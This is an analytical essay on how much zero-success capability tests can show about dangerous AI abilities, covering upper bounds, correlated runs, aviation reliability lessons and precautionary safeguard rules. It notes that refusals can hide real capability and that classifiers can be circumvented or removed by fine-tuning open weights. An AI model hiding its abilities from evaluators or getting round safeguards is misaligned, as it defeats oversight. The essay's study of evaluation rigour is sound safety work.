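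Kaur counts harmful outputs, such as a dangerous answer to a dangerous question. A model that knows the answer but refuses to give it produces no harmful output, so from 299 clean results testers can conclude that harmful answers are rare under those prompts, but not that the model lacks the knowledge. The same arithmetic applies to an agent that fails a task, but testers must remove the refusals before they can argue that the model is unable to do it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required this for its own tests.

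The runs also have to be independent. An expert who sends a model a hundred messages, each adapted to the previous reply, has run only one trial. If a tester writes 30 variants of a task and runs each ten times, a mild correlation of 0.1 among the runs of a variant makes the 300 runs equivalent to about 158 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1.0% to about 1.9%. If all ten runs of a variant always ended the same way, the 300 runs would be equivalent to 30, and the bound would be 9.5%. Repeated attempts usually agreed in METR's record, so it is closer to the second case.

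Kaur adds that a test result has little meaning unless the tester knows how often the test detects the ability in models that have it. Measuring that rate requires a reference model known to have the ability, and no such model exists for a task that no model has completed. A human solution, as in the Terminal-Bench audit, shows that the task is possible, but not that the testers' prompts and tools would have brought out the ability in a model that had it.

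### Why aviation does not rely on testing

Engineers who write flight-control software met this problem decades ago. Civil aviation regulators want a catastrophic failure of a critical system to be less likely than about one in a billion per hour of flight. By the same formula, showing this at 95% confidence would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would need about 342 years.

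Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined ways around this. They found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the rate at which programmers find and fix faults, also need impractical amounts of testing. They also considered having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a vote among the versions' outputs. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours and the failures were independent, two versions would almost never fail together. But Butler and Finelli argued that experiments could not confirm independence at such low failure rates, and that the arguments for assuming it were too weak. The bound of 1 in 2,700 for "Implement paper" depends on the same kind of assumption.

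Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if the only evidence about a system is that it has run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is about one half. The same reasoning produced the 48% chance that an agent that had failed ten runs would succeed at least once in ten more. They also considered combining test results with other kinds of evidence and found that the required levels of dependability still could not be demonstrated.

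Aviation regulators certify software without requiring a measured failure rate. Their rules focus on how engineers specify, write, review and test a program, and are stricter where a failure would be worse. This approach applies only partly to neural networks, because engineers don't write the weights and reviewers can't compare them with a specification.

AI testers can meet a tolerance of 1% or 0.1% for a task, which is far less demanding than aviation's one in a billion. But their evidence goes out of date quickly, because a deployed model gains better tools and new models replace it within months, whereas flight software stays the same between certifications.

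### Judgement, or safeguards by default

One argument is that a qualitative margin, set by experts who look at all the evidence, is the best anyone can do. Anthropic has moved in this direction since 2024, and the EU's drafters allow it. Goemans and colleagues made the same choice for their overall risk threshold. The argument is strong for threats such as CB-2, where nobody can count successes. A poorly supported number can also do harm if a company treats it as permission to proceed. An agent that passes a "1%" test run with poor prompts may be more dangerous than one that a sceptical expert has spent a week assessing.

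The record of expert judgement is not very reassuring, though. By May 2026, the time horizon on METR's chart had almost reached the level that the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected at the end of the year. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision, and both work for the company that wants to release the model. Outside experts could comment, but except in high-stakes cases their comments could come after the decision. Experts who use a qualitative margin can still publish the figures that exist, such as the number of runs, the upper bound and the growth they assumed. Kaur points out that this requires nothing a laboratory doesn't already have.

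The other reply is to stop asking for proof of inability beyond a certain point and to adopt safeguards when the proof fails, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. The width of the interval then matters less, because uncertainty leads to safeguards rather than release without them. The developer has to recognize when it can no longer rule out a first success, but it doesn't have to forecast the date.

To apply this consistently, a developer has to decide how much doubt to accept. Kaur derives the limit by comparing how bad the two possible mistakes are. If releasing a dangerous model without protection is L times as bad as taking an unnecessary precaution, the precaution is worth taking whenever the odds that the model is dangerous exceed 1 to L.

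AISI's network attack shows how this could work. Suppose a model with a 30% success rate is dangerous, the only alternative is a model that never succeeds, and the developer considers the two equally likely before testing. The dangerous model would fail ten times in a row 2.8% of the time, so after ten failures the odds that the model is dangerous are about 1 to 35. If L is 100, the developer should add the safeguards after ten failures but could go without them after thirteen. If a 1% success rate is already dangerous, going without them would require 459 failures in a row. These counts cover only the model under test, and growth in capabilities before the next assessment would raise them.

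The rule has drawbacks and gaps. Classifiers that block dangerous biology will also block some legitimate research. Safeguards can also fail, and a company that has found no way around its classifiers in 300 independent attempts can claim only that at most about 1% of such attempts would succeed. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, a difficulty Anthropic noted in 2023.

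The rule also works only if the next set of safeguards exists. Those safeguards existed for Opus 4 because Anthropic had spent more than a year preparing ASL-3. Version 2.2 of the policy had thresholds that would probably or certainly require ASL-4 protections, but Anthropic had not yet written down what those protections were.
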